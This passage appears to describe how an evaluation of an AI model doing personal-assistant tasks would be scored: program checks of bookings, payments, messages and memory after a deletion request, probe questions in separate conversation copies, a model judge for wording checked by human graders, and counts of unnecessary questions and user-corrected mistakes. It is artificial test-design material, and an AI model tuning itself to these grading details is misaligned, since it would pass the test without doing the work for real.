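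To score the test, a program would check bookings, payments, sent messages and what remained in the memory store after the deletion request. Questions asked in separate copies of the conversation would test what the assistant took the plan to be. A model judge would grade only wording, such as whether the assistant had labelled the lunch price as a guess, and human graders would check its grades on a sample that includes many failures. The results would list the five events separately, along with the numbers of unnecessary questions and of mistakes the user had to correct.
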